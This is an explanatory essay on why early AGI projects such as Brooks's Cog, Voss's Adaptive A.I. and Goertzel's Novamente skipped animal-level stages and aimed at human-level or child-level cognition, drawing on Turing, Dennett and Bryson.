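# Why early artificial general intelligence projects might skip animal-level modules and aim directly at human-level cognition

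## What it means to skip animal-level intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system that can learn and perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, whereas a narrow system handles only one kind. A project can try to build AGI by following a staged plan, which works up through the animals, from an artificial insect to a reptile, a dog and an ape, before attempting a human mind. Or it can follow a direct plan and aim at a human mind from the start, usually a child's mind that people would then teach.

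Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took ten years to build a robot insect and planned to build a reptile and a small mammal next. Instead, as Jackson reported in *He saw that it was good* (1999), he decided to jump "straight to a human being" with a humanoid robot called Cog. His original plan to work up through animals was unusual in AI research. In a 2018 essay on the early days of the field, Brooks wrote that human-level intelligence was the inspiration from the start, and probably what drew most researchers in for sixty years.

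People who argue about the direct plan often confuse two questions. The first is whether a project must build an animal-level system before it attempts a human-level one. The second is whether a human-level system must have the abilities that animals have, such as seeing and moving about. Someone can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

### Human-level, animal-level, module

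A system is human-level if it can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Researchers disagree about which tasks to count, and this is part of why they disagree about whether AGI needs animal abilities. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop, borrows a test from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders: AI reaches human level when machines can do most of the tasks people are paid to do. The choice of test affects what a project can skip. A machine that can neither see nor move things would do badly on Nilsson's test, because a lot of paid work consists of lifting, cutting, driving and cleaning, but it might do well on a test of mathematics, writing and conversation.

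Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" because they found a human level very difficult to define, given how uneven people's abilities are across different kinds of task.

A system is animal-level if it matches the overall abilities of a named animal. A dog-level system would perceive, move, learn and pursue goals about as well as a dog does. The word "level" misleadingly suggests a single scale running from insects up to people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes narrow AI as fitting awkwardly on such a scale because it ranks below people for doing so few things, yet does some of them better than people can. A chess program, for example, can outplay any human but cannot find its way out of a room. If abilities are this uneven, a machine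 could match people at some tasks without first having been anything like a dog.

A module is a subsystem with its own function, such as vision, motor control or spatial memory. Modules are convenient for engineers, but it is less clear that brains divide along the same lines. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993), the proposal for Cog, cites a patient with brain damage who could look at a picture of a dolphin and talk about its habitat and its role in the US military. When asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was either a fish or a bird. His knowledge of dolphins was not stored in one place where a designer could copy it or leave it out.

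### Skipping a stage and skipping a component

Skipping a stage means never building a system that matches a given animal overall, while skipping a component means leaving out a subsystem that animals have. A project can skip one without skipping the other, as the ability to find a hidden object illustrates.

This ability depends on what psychologists call object permanence, the understanding that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a 2018 review of dog cognition, treats whether animals have it as the simplest question researchers have asked about them in the tradition of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described child development as a series of stages. Children start to search for fully hidden objects at around 8 to 12 months, according to *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis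 catus) using violation-of-expectancy* (Forman, Rowe and Leavens, 2025) describes the whole sequence. Young infants do not look for a covered object. Later they retrieve one that is partly covered, then one that they watched somebody hide, then one that somebody moved between several hiding places in plain view. By 18 to 24 months they can find an object that somebody moved covertly, for instance inside a closed container. Dogs, cats, and various primates and birds can find a hidden object if they see it being moved. Only great apes have given compelling evidence that they can find one moved covertly, though researchers still argue about birds.

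Object permanence is an ability that dogs have and that human infants acquire before they can say much. A project can include it without first building an animal-level system. Chen and Weng did this in *Developmental Learning*, where they put a computational model of object permanence on a robot and examined how the robot behaved as its perception developed through experience. A project modelled on a child would also reach this ability early, since Adams and colleagues, following Piaget, list the search for hidden objects among the milestones of a child's first two years. Aiming directly at human-level cognition can therefore still involve many intermediate steps, as long as they are steps in human development.

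The opposite case is also possible. Suppose a laboratory builds an artificial dog that fetches balls from behind the sofa, then writes its human-level system from scratch as a program that reasons over typed sentences, reusing nothing from the dog. The laboratory has gone through the dog stage, but its final system still has no way to look for anything.

Early AI programs also did without the ability to track objects, though less obviously. For decades the standard test bed was the "blocks world", a simulated table with blocks on it. Brooks recalls that researchers gave their programs the positions or edges of the blocks as input. A program with a complete list of the blocks never has to work out where one has gone. The researchers had some justification, because Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis had shown that a computer could recover the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene, and others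 took that to mean that perception was solvable in principle.

A middle course is to postpone a component. Adams and colleagues proposed to "finesse" vision and fine motor control in some of their test scenarios, using a rough substitute or even a human helper until something better existed. They declined to say which abilities should come first, because existing projects took them in radically different orders. Developmental roboticists often started with perception and movement, while researchers who worked with logic found it more natural to start with language and inference. Adams and colleagues also repeated a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture which meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest. This is a reason not to postpone vision, but it also counts against staged plans, since the architecture of an artificial dog might not extend to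 that of an ape.

Passing a single test also falls far short of matching an animal. Forman and colleagues hid a toy in one of two boxes in front of 18 pet cats in their own homes. About 56% of the cats did not find it, and 42% of those that failed made no attempt, although earlier studies had shown that cats can do this. A machine could outscore these cats partly because several of them seem not to have been trying.

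The table shows how the distinction applies to four approaches. The third row refers to the AI design that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, described in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and take actions.

| Approach | Animal stages | Animal components |
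|---|---|---|
| Classical symbolic AI | Skipped | Mostly left out, on the assumption that a robot body could come later |
| Cog | Reptile and mammal skipped, after the robot insects | Kept: vision, hearing, a torso and arms |
| Yudkowsky's design | Skipped | Senses kept, as one layer of the design |
| Language models | Skipped | Absent from text-only models; many later ones take in images and sound |

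Nobody in the table built a dog. The approaches differ in the right-hand column, and most of the serious disagreement is there too.

### Turing's child machine

The direct plan is about as old as the field. Alan Turing proposed a version of it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. In the game, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play well, at least against a blind man. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate might fill the storage in fifty years, so he thought "some more expeditious method" was desirable.

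Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could try to write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it and need not wait for a lucky mutation. The process starts with a child machine and doesn't involve building artificial animals at any stage.

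Turing also wrote that "we need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc." He gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but could be educated because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. He considered this communication essential. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the machine also needs a channel through which it can take orders in some language. Turing did not compare the machine with animals here, but an artificial dog would have to learn mostly from rewards and punishments, which is slower than learning from instructions, as a machine that understood language could.

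"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with two proposals for where to start. Turing wrote that many people thought a very abstract activity, such as chess, would be best. It could also be argued, he wrote, that it was best to give the machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. The second proposal is slightly at odds with his lack of concern about eyes earlier in the paper. Both approaches aim directly at human abilities, but they differ on whether the machine needs senses to acquire them.

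The abstract route prevailed at first, in large part because equipment was limited. In an earlier report, from 1948, Turing had considered a machine that fully imitates a person and concluded that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough. As Brooks tells it, Turing therefore favoured starting with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics. Early AI researchers, who had hardly any means of connecting a camera to a computer, made the same choice. Turing said that he had no very convincing positive arguments that the child machine would work, and reported that he had taught a simple one a few things by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

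### Reasons for going straight to a human mind

Later advocates of the direct plan gave reasons of quite different kinds:

- A working life is limited. Brooks told Jackson that he saw his own mortality getting in the way of the reptile and the mammal.
- Computing power had arrived. Brooks and Stein argued in 1993 that for the first time there was plausibly enough of it to attempt a humanoid.
- People can teach a humanlike machine through ordinary contact, for example by guiding its arm or voicing approval.
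- Designers need not follow evolution's order, because, as Yudkowsky argued, they can plan several parts together and evolution cannot.
- Even a primitive general intelligence could help to build a better one, which an artificial lizard presumably could not.
- People have written down a vast amount of what they know and how they reason, and there is no comparable record from any other animal for a machine to learn from.

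These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Brooks's mortality gave him a good reason to skip the reptile stage, but it is not evidence about whether that stage was necessary. The computing argument shows only that an attempt had become practical. Yudkowsky's point about evolution's order is directly relevant to whether animal stages are necessary, and the abundance of human text is relevant to whether the same abilities can be acquired another way.

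The objections are mostly about what a project loses by skipping animal-level intelligence. One is that words and symbols need grounding, a connection through perception and action to the things they stand for, and starting from symbols leaves their origin unexplained. Another is that most of the complexity in a human being evolved before general intelligence did, as Yudkowsky himself says, so a direct plan has to supply or replace that complexity. Designers may also omit something essential without noticing, as Yudkowsky thinks the first AI researchers did when they assumed that the senses were irrelevant. Finally, a staged plan lets the builders test a complete working creature at every step, which a direct plan does not.

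*Artificial general intelligence* (Smith, 2008), a position statement for an AGI conference, went further and suggested that simple animals, perhaps even single-celled ones, already display general intelligence because they cope with changing surroundings. Engineers find that capability hard to design, so the skipped stages may contain the hard part of the problem. This is a fair objection to the direct plan, but a staged plan faces the same difficulty. Brooks noted in 2018 that researchers knew the complete wiring of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* but still could not simulate much of its behaviour, so a project that had to finish the worm before moving on to insects might never have reached them.

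## Why Rodney Brooks moved from robot insects to a humanoid

Brooks began with robot insects. *The attentional spotlight* (Bryson, 2006) is a memoir of the Cog project by Joanna Bryson, who worked on it as a graduate student from 1993 to 1995. According to Bryson, Brooks planned to understand insects by building some, then to build an iguana, then a cat, and then, if the cat went well, possibly a human.

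Brooks expected to work his way up this series by controlling his robots with many simple modules arranged in layers. He described two of the layers to Jackson: the lower one steered the robot around obstacles and the upper one sent it towards a target, and when the two conflicted the lower one took priority. Brooks and Stein explain that this made the designer's job easier, because a layer for exploring could ignore obstacles if a layer for avoiding them was already running underneath. They tested the robot each time they added a layer, and called the whole procedure a "simplistic and crude analogy to evolutionary development". The method could produce elaborate systems, such as a six-legged robot built by Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal, which had 19 motors and ran more than 1,500 small processes at once on a single processor.

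The later animals would have more layers. Brooks told Jackson that he wanted to "recapitulate phylogeny in a single robot" (phylogeny is the evolutionary history of a species). This is a strong form of staged plan, since each creature was supposed to be the working foundation for the next.

### The decision in 1992

Brooks took a sabbatical in 1992 and returned planning to build a humanoid. According to Bryson, he had won tenure, after much dispute and delay, for modelling "at least a bit of insect intelligence", and he decided to go straight to a human because he "only had one more major fight left in him". Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, a profile of Breazeal, similarly reports that he came back with one big project left, an android inspired by Commander Data from *Star Trek*. He told Jackson that the reason was his own mortality.

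Brooks had reason to worry about time, even in his late thirties. He told Jackson that the insect had taken ten years (closer to eight, if he started soon after joining MIT's AI Lab in 1984). If the iguana and the cat had each taken ten more, he would have started on the human in about 2012, in his late fifties. Bryson's wording also suggests that the insect stage was not really finished, because Brooks had modelled only a bit of insect intelligence and was still well short of matching an insect.

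These accounts are recollections, and they probably all go back to Brooks himself. Bryson joined the project after the decision and cites an article by David Freedman in *Wired* (1994) for the story. Bryson (1995), in *Q & A about Cog*, called the magazine's article "kind of shoddy", though with some reasonable points. Still, the accounts agree with one another, and somebody would be unlikely to invent a reason as unflattering as "I was running out of time" afterwards. They are decent evidence of why Brooks changed course, and he doesn't say in any of them that he had come to think the iguana and the cat were unnecessary.

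Brooks told MIT News in 1998 that a robot like Commander Data "probably won't happen in my lifetime", but that the dream of a thinking robot drove him. Going straight to a humanoid, without building the animals in between, let him work on the problem he cared about most, whether or not he could finish it.

### The technical case

In their August 1993 proposal, Brooks and Stein gave three main reasons for attempting a humanoid and did not mention mortality.

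The first was computing power. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) had already argued that the design of computers strongly influenced how researchers thought about thinking. In the proposal, he and Stein suggested that the machines available at the time had shaped much of classical AI, and that parallel computers, with many processors working at once, gave researchers a chance to start again. A humanoid must process continuous data from cameras, microphones and touch sensors while it coordinates its eyes, neck and arms. None of these jobs is very large, but they must all run at the same time. Brooks and Stein therefore wanted many modest processors with fixed connections between them, whereas most buyers of parallel computers wanted to finish one enormous calculation quickly.

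The second reason was that a robot with fast sensors and motors could interact with people on their own time scale. The third reason, which depended on this speed, was that people could teach the robot by moving its arms or telling it that it had done well.

More computing power would have helped with an iguana too, so the first reason does not favour a humanoid over a reptile. The other two reasons do, because people would have much less to work with when teaching an artificial iguana.

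In the proposal, Brooks and Stein also took seriously a hypothesis of the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson that human thought and language rest on patterns of bodily experience. Bryson gives the example of a path in *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, written while she was on the project. People learn what a path is by going to places, and later understand growing up, or a career, as a journey along one. If concepts depend on the body in this way, a robot with an iguana's body would acquire an iguana's concepts, and building robot animals first might teach the wrong things. Brooks made the same point to MIT News (1994): "We don't want our robots to be aliens."

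This is a good argument for giving a robot a human body, but Cog had no legs and could not go anywhere, so it could not have learned about paths in the way Bryson describes.

Brooks and Stein's funding proposal is a better record of the technical case in 1993 than an interview, because they wrote it before they had any results to explain away. But they were writing to persuade reviewers, and people don't mention a professor's remaining energy in a grant application. The personal and technical reasons are compatible. Brooks wanted to skip ahead because life is short, and new computers made the attempt look plausible. Neither set of reasons includes an argument that a cat's abilities are easy to build, or that a designer can get them automatically by starting with a human. Brooks and Stein called their move from mobile robots a "quantum leap" and expected the main benefits to lie "in the striving,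 rather than in the constructed artifact".

### Why a two-year-old

Bryson writes that Brooks chose to build a two-year-old to make the job easier. The fullest defence of starting with a child came from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University who was part of the team. In *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, Dennett (1994) accepted that engineers could in principle build a complete adult mind by hand, but thought it might be too much work. He compared it to making *Schindler's List* entirely by computer animation. Every frame is only a grid of grey dots, so this is possible, but it is vastly easier to film actors and let them supply the detail. Similarly, a robot with an infancy would get from the world and the people in it the detail that programmers could not supply.

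Dennett estimated that a machine able to deal with people on human terms would need millions, if not billions, of separate items of knowledge about the world. Programmers on Douglas Lenat's Cyc project were entering such items one by one. Dennett and his colleagues were gambling that a robot with a body could learn them instead.

Dennett listed several things that the designers would build into the infant Cog: a crude alarm system to stop it from punching itself in the eye, software that picked out faces, and a disposition to keep its "mother's" face in view. Several graduate students were candidates for the role of mother. Cog would have to learn language "the hard way", without the innate language faculty that Noam Chomsky attributes to children. Dennett hoped that untrained visitors would spend hours teaching Cog without pay.

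He also asked how Cog could retrace millions of years of evolution in a few months or years in a laboratory, which is the obvious objection to skipping the animal stage. He gave two answers. First, the designers could build whatever one version of Cog learned into the next version from the start. Animals cannot inherit what their parents learned in this way, so the process might run far faster than evolution. Second, the designers could add a patch whenever they saw a shortcoming, which natural selection cannot do. Both answers are sound, but they only explain how improvements could accumulate quickly once the robot is learning useful things. Neither addresses how much a designer must put in before the robot learns anything worth copying.

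Bryson was more cautious, even while working on Cog. She wrote that it would not be easy to give the robot the two years a baby has before it begins to combine words, because each failure would take too long to discover. She suggested relying on learning only where the designers could not determine a behaviour in advance. The direct plan already skipped animals, and she thought the designers could also skip some stages of childhood. For example, a baby may have to learn that a kind voice is a good thing, but the designers could build that reward in. She warned against building in too much, because hard-wiring the handling of objects might deprive Cog of a mechanism it would later need for language.

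By 2006 Bryson had come to doubt that a two-year-old was the right target. She suspected that a skilled adult would be more like a behaviour-based robot than a two-year-old is. In Brooks's original scheme, a robot had no general memory. Each module stored only its current state, from a short list the programmer had written beforehand. That works for an insect that is either avoiding a wall or not. But a two-year-old is still forming the categories it will later use to sort what it sees, so it must store a great deal of experience that it cannot yet classify.

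Her point is quite reasonable, though it sounds paradoxical. A fixed routine can imitate an expert tennis player's serve fairly well because the serve is one practised movement, whereas a child is mostly engaged in acquiring routines. Brooks made the task easier by asking for fewer abilities, but harder by choosing an age at which almost everything depends on the kind of learning that his method handled worst. The cat might have been a better choice. Nobody built an artificial cat, but since cats learn too, one might have exposed the problem with memory sooner and at less expense.

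### Cog's body and its four themes

The first version of Cog fell well short of the proposal. Brooks and Stein began building it in the summer of 1993 from spare stock and cheap parts, and their budget stretched to an immobile torso without arms or hearing, with black-and-white vision. (Three decades later, Brooks gave 1992 as the year his group started on Cog, which is the year of the decision.)

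Dennett described a fuller version of Cog in 1994. It was about the size of an adult, with a fixed base instead of legs. It could bend and twist at the waist and turn its head. Each eye had one camera for a wide view and another for detail, and the eyes could fix on about three points a second, compared with four or five for a person. The design included four microphones and two arms with simple hands. Its computer had 64 processors, each roughly equivalent to a Macintosh II, a desktop computer of the late 1980s.

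By 1998 the robot had 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints could move. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) organised the work around four themes that they believed were essential to human intelligence and made it easier to build.

- **Development.** A child builds new skills on old ones. Three of the researchers had Cog learn first which eye movement would bring a given point into the centre of its view. They then reused that map when it learned to point an arm at the same place, which made the second task easier.
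- **Social interaction.** People teach infants by simplifying tasks for them and directing their attention. Cog could find a face at the edge of its view, turn its eyes to it and locate the person's eyes. It also copied nods and shakes of the head.
- **Embodiment.** A body can do some of the work that would otherwise need computation. Each joint in Cog's arms had its own oscillator, a small program producing a rhythm, which adjusted to what it sensed at that joint. No signals passed between the oscillators. When Cog held a Slinky spring between its hands, the two arms fell into step because each could feel the other's pull through the spring, and without the spring they moved independently.
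- **Integration.** The senses help one another. Things that make a noise often move, so one researcher used the sight of a moving object to train Cog to judge where a sound was coming from.

The developmental theme is in effect a plan whose stages come from childhood. It kept an advantage that Brooks had valued in the animal series, where each new ability built on one that already worked.

### The timeline and the results

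The proposal's timeline runs from September 1993 to September 1997, starting with eye movements and ending with language, imagination and the emergence of "multiple drafts".

The last item refers to Dennett's theory that consciousness does not happen in any single place in the brain. In his view, many processes interpret events at the same time, and no master version exists apart from them. The theory appealed to people who built robots out of many modules without a central model of the world. Brooks and Stein proposed to test it by comparing two kinds of humanoid, one that acted continuously on its sensory input and one that first built an elaborate model of its surroundings. If Dennett was right, the first should behave more like a person.

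Bryson writes that multiple drafts were due to emerge by 1996. She adds that the funding agency, the US National Science Foundation, had insisted on dates, and that Brooks and Stein removed them from the version they published in a journal. The funding bid failed.

The table compares some items on the timeline with where the work stood in 1998, as Brooks and colleagues reported it. The entry on turn-taking comes from an interview with Brooks.

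| Planned for 1993 to 1997 | Position by about 1998 |
|---|---|
| Quick eye movements and a steady gaze | Working, partly through learning |
| Locating sounds | Working, with training from vision |
| Reaching and grasping | Pointing at targets; hands that learned to grasp |
| Recognising faces | Finding faces and eyes |
| Taking turns | Only when a person supplied the turns |
| A first form of language | Communication with people still an open question |
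| Imagination and the use of symbols | Not among the results |
| Multiple drafts | Not among the results |

The team did fairly well on the first half of its list and hardly started on the second. In 1995, Bryson had said that she did not expect Cog to be able to describe anything, at least not soon. In 2006, she wrote that the project had never come close to testing Dennett's ideas in the way its members had hoped.

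Dennett therefore contributed mostly to the thinking around the robot, bringing ideas and visitors to the group. One visitor, the pain specialist Nikola Grahek, gave the students a seminar. Brooks asked the students whether Cog might need something like pain to protect itself. Bryson recalls that none of them was eager to take on the work, although Dennett had said that designers would have to provide a basic alarm system from the start.

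Cog's turn-taking could make it look more capable than it was. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks described a videotape of Breazeal and the robot passing the time with a whiteboard eraser. They appeared to be taking turns, but nobody had programmed Cog to do that. Breazeal was unconsciously fitting her actions around the robot's, much as a mother does with a baby. This encouraged Brooks, because it meant Cog would not need trained teachers. It was also a warning about how to judge the results, since he noted that Cog felt "eerily human" even to the students who had designed it and knew how simple it was inside.

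This weakens a test Brooks had set himself. He told MIT News in 1994 that he would know the project had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. People can feel that way about a machine that has little more than a moving head. The Los Angeles Times (2002), reviewing Brooks's book *Flesh and Machines*, credited Cog and its successor Kismet with evoking emotional responses, although neither could do most of what a two-year-old does.

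### Kismet

Breazeal started building Kismet in the summer of 1997 because she saw a flaw in the plan to raise Cog as a child. Cog was about six feet five inches tall, with broad shoulders and no facial expressions. "No one is going to treat Cog like an infant," she told Discover. If she was right, Cog's body undermined one of the main reasons for building a humanoid, which was that people would teach it without being asked.

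She took a spare Cog head and added large blue eyes, eyebrows, lips and ears that moved. Kismet's software gave it drives for company, things to look at, and rest, each with a preferred range. When Kismet had been without company for too long, its face became sad and it looked for a person. When somebody overwhelmed it, it looked annoyed and turned away. Visitors quickly began to look after Kismet, though it could not yet learn from them when *Discover* published its profile.

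Breazeal had been reading about child development and had come to see infants as "the simplest people". After finding a two-year-old too difficult, the group moved to a younger human rather than going back to the iguana. It still hoped to return to the older child. India Environment Portal's *Little brother`s tale*, a news report from the period, describes a plan to use what the researchers learned from Kismet to bring Cog to the intelligence of a two-year-old.

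Brooks's group had stopped developing Cog by 2003. The group developed seven humanoid platforms in all, and in 2008 Brooks founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of humanoid robots.

### What one failure can show

Cog never became anything like a two-year-old, but this is poor evidence that Brooks should have built a robot cat instead, because many other things could have caused the failure.

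Cog's computer may have been too small. Dennett called Cog's brain tiny and wrote that the project would be "forlorn" if the team had overestimated the adequacy of its computing by as little as a factor of ten. The control method had very little room for memory, which Bryson thought a child needed above all. The body was late, incomplete and the wrong size for an infant. Money was short from the beginning, and by 1998 part of it came from a military research grant for work on vision, which may partly explain why so many of the results concern Cog's eyes. The work was also divided among students who needed separate theses, and Brooks and Stein had warned that not all the pieces would fit together. An artificial cat built by the same people, with the same computer and budget, would have faced nearly all of these difficulties.

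In 1998 Brooks and colleagues wrote that they still did not know how Cog should combine a newly learned spatial skill with an older one, how it should organise its memory, or how subsystems with conflicting goals could act coherently. A cat has to solve all of these problems. Someone who favours the staged plan can fairly say that they would have been better studied in a simpler robot. But Brooks could answer that he would have met the same problems building a robot cat, so he lost nothing by skipping it. Cog's record fits both views. To decide between them, somebody would have had to build a cat-level robot first and see whether that made a human-level one easier to build.

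Cog's record counts against the idea that a project can skip low-level work by aiming directly at human-level cognition. Many animals can do most of what Cog learned to do, such as steady their gaze, turn towards a sound and reach for an object. Breazeal and another student also modelled Cog's attention system on the superior colliculus, a brain region that vertebrates use to turn towards what they see and hear, and the group based some of Cog's arm control on biological models of spinal circuits.

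## What the first projects to call themselves AGI planned to build

Peter Voss, in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), counted Cog among the projects closest to his own, but thought it was confined to the niche of elementary contact with people and objects. At his company, Adaptive A.I., he was building a system that he hoped could learn anything. By 2001, several researchers with similar ambitions had decided to write a book together. Voss and Jovanović (2023) recount in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 for the book's title.

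Voss planned to start with a general intelligence that could do roughly what an animal can, while Goertzel planned to start at roughly the level of a toddler. Goertzel's company then built a virtual dog, despite his plan.

### Voss's direct path

Voss subtitled his chapter "the direct path to AGI", but he wrote that he was concentrating on "low-level (i.e. roughly animal level) cognitive ability", and he put off abstract thought, language and formal logic until later. He used "direct" to mean that he would not spend effort on commercial applications, hand-loaded databases or robot bodies along the way.

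He placed generality on a continuum from genetically fixed responses, which allow no adaptation, through the flexible learning of an animal such as a dog, to the general learning ability of self-aware humans. The scale measures how wide a range of things a creature can learn, regardless of what it already knows.

In Voss's account, the core requirements of general intelligence are senses that pick up features of a real or simulated world, a coherent way to store this information, and adaptable ways of acting. The senses also ground the system's concepts. The system must keep revising its knowledge, handle patterns that unfold over time, and choose what to attend to, because the world contains far more detail than any system can use. Language is not among these requirements, and a dog meets all of them.

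Voss started at the animal level because he thought most of the work lay in reaching it. He wrote that high-level cognition needs "only modest structural improvements from animal capability", citing the small differences between humans and higher animals in genetics, evolutionary timetable and early development. He gave this evidence only a short paragraph, though his order of work depends on it. If he was right, a team that starts with language is working on the last and smallest part of the problem. He called language, robotics and formal logic a "costly sideshow" at that stage.

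Voss planned to reach an animal's level of learning without building a complete animal such as a dog. He proposed giving his system radically reduced senses and movement, arguing that Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking reached high intelligence without full use of theirs. (Turing had also used Keller as an example.) He expected the prototype to exceed higher animals in some respects and fall far short in others, such as sensory and motor skill. Keller and Hawking show that a human brain can manage with limited senses or movement, but that is weaker evidence about a machine that starts without a human brain.

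The system was designed to learn much as a trained dog does. It recorded what it sensed as sets of numerical features and stored them in one network. It merged new patterns with old ones that were similar enough, linked patterns that occurred together, and deleted those that proved unimportant. It learned actions from a teacher or by trying things at random, and feedback strengthened or weakened the connection between a situation and a response. Voss held that abstract thought, language and logic are more elaborate forms of these abilities and need no further basic mechanism. He acknowledged that this was controversial.

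Voss proposed three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds. In one, the system would steer a creature around obstacles and harmful objects to reach hidden rewards, and would learn to perform on command, which Voss compared to teaching a dog tricks. In another, it would watch a secure building for anything abnormal. In the third, it would move a simulated eye in response to spoken instructions and name at least a hundred objects aloud, which no dog can do. Voss wrote that programs had done such things many times before, but he wanted to show that one system could learn all of them without task-specific programming.

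### Novamente's virtual pets

Voss thought that Goertzel's project, Novamente, was probably the closest to his in aiming at general intelligence. But he objected that its programmers built in high-level methods of reasoning, so its symbols might not be grounded in anything the system had sensed.

Goertzel told Norm Nason in *Ben Goertzel* (2007) that Novamente rested on three main algorithms: a logic engine that reasoned with probabilities, a method for evolving small programs, and a scheme for deciding which knowledge deserved attention. Any of them alone would need exponentially more computing as problems became more complex, but together they were supposed to avoid this by passing parts of a problem to one another. Goertzel wanted the full logic engine there from the beginning, though an animal would not have needed it. Goertzel's *Post-Embodied AI* explains that before the pets, the plan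 combined teaching in ordinary language, loading in formally encoded knowledge, and control of a simple embodied agent.

In September 2007 Novamente announced that it would put its software into virtual pets for online worlds such as Second Life. Mark Ward of BBC News reported that talking parrots and babies were to follow. This looks like a staged plan to move up from a dog to a parrot to a human infant.

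Goertzel's group intended the pets' learning method, which it called imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning, for embodied systems without language. To teach a pet to fetch a stick, the owner's avatar demonstrates, and the software searches for a short procedure that would produce similar behaviour. It can estimate how good a candidate is by comparing the result with the demonstration, so the owner doesn't have to watch every attempt. The pet then tries a promising candidate, and the owner rewards it or doesn't, and can also correct it while it is still moving. To search, the software could either make small changes to one procedure and keep the improvements, or breed a population of procedures and use statistics about the better ones to produce the next generation.

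Duncan added in Digital Trends that the pets would be able to find their own way around, draw inferences and learn from one another.

Goertzel told Nason that Novamente supported itself from 2001 to 2006 with consulting jobs in fields such as data mining, bioinformatics and finance. In early 2007 it concentrated on virtual agents, partly because they suited its long-term AGI goals better than the other work and partly because a small software firm does better in a narrow market. The Escapist also reported that he expected strong demand for "smart" pets. UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007) gives his research reason, that releasing virtual "babies or pets" also brings in a huge number of people to teach them. Simulated bodies are also cheap, whereas robots had often proved expensive and slow to work with. He suggested that owners might pay for extra knowledge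 for their pets, or for a virtual baby's schooling.

"Babies or pets" suggests that the choice of animal mattered little to the research. Goertzel divided building an AGI into architecture, knowledge representation, learning, and teaching, and he told Nason that virtual worlds addressed only teaching. The architecture was meant for a mind that would go through Piaget's stages of childhood, and the plan did not require the dog to work well before work on the toddler could begin. The pet was a product and a way to recruit teachers, whereas Brooks meant his iguana to be a foundation for the next creature.

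The pets probably did contribute a teaching method. In 2009 Goertzel and a colleague proposed a preschool for artificial toddlers, and the AGI roadmap he helped write lists an example task for it. The agent learns to build something out of blocks, such as a pyramid, from imitation, reinforcement and spoken instruction, and it should learn faster than it does from imitation and reinforcement alone. The pets learned by imitation and reinforcement, so the task in effect measures how much spoken instruction adds to the way they were taught. I infer the connection from the similarity of the two methods.

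### The preschool and the roadmap

Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, described places in virtual worlds for teaching and evaluating early systems, modelled loosely on human preschools. The version in the roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, has separate areas for blocks, conversation, handling objects, ball play and role play. A robot or a simulated child could attend. It would need to show cognitive abilities similar to a child's, but would not have to copy a child's behaviour exactly.

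Twelve researchers published the roadmap in *AI Magazine* in spring 2012. They had trouble deciding where a road to AGI should begin, because existing projects started from such different places, and they settled on human development from birth to adulthood. Their map has two axes. One follows Piaget's four stages: sensing and moving in infancy, then mental images and language, then concrete logic, and finally abstract reasoning. The other follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and from their culture's tools, such as books and calculators.

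The authors had already collected scenarios from the participants and later placed them on the map. They adopted human development as a common frame for people who disagreed about method, and did not present it as evidence that animal stages are unnecessary. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, a note from the period, said that one path on the roadmap might follow evolution's. But its example was *Homo habilis*, an early human known for using tools and already well beyond the level of a dog.

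Adams and colleagues counted seven scenarios but described only six under separate headings. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, which they put at the far corner of the map.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | What kind of body it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn unfamiliar games from the picture, the sound and the score | A game controller |
| Preschool | Build, play, talk and act out roles | A robot or a simulated child |
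| Reading | Work through the grade-school curriculum and take the children's tests | None, but it must understand pictures |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a film in words, or turn a story into a film | None |
| High school | Keep up with a real class and get on with the other students | An avatar on a screen |
| Coffee | Enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee to order | A complete robot |

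Early video games such as *Pong* need no language, so an animal-like learner could at least attempt the first scenario. The others depend heavily on language or human customs. In the high school scenario, hidden staff could, if necessary, see and hear for the agent and describe the classroom to it in symbols. In the coffee test, which comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the robot gets no such help. It can ask the householder questions, but nobody may physically assist it.

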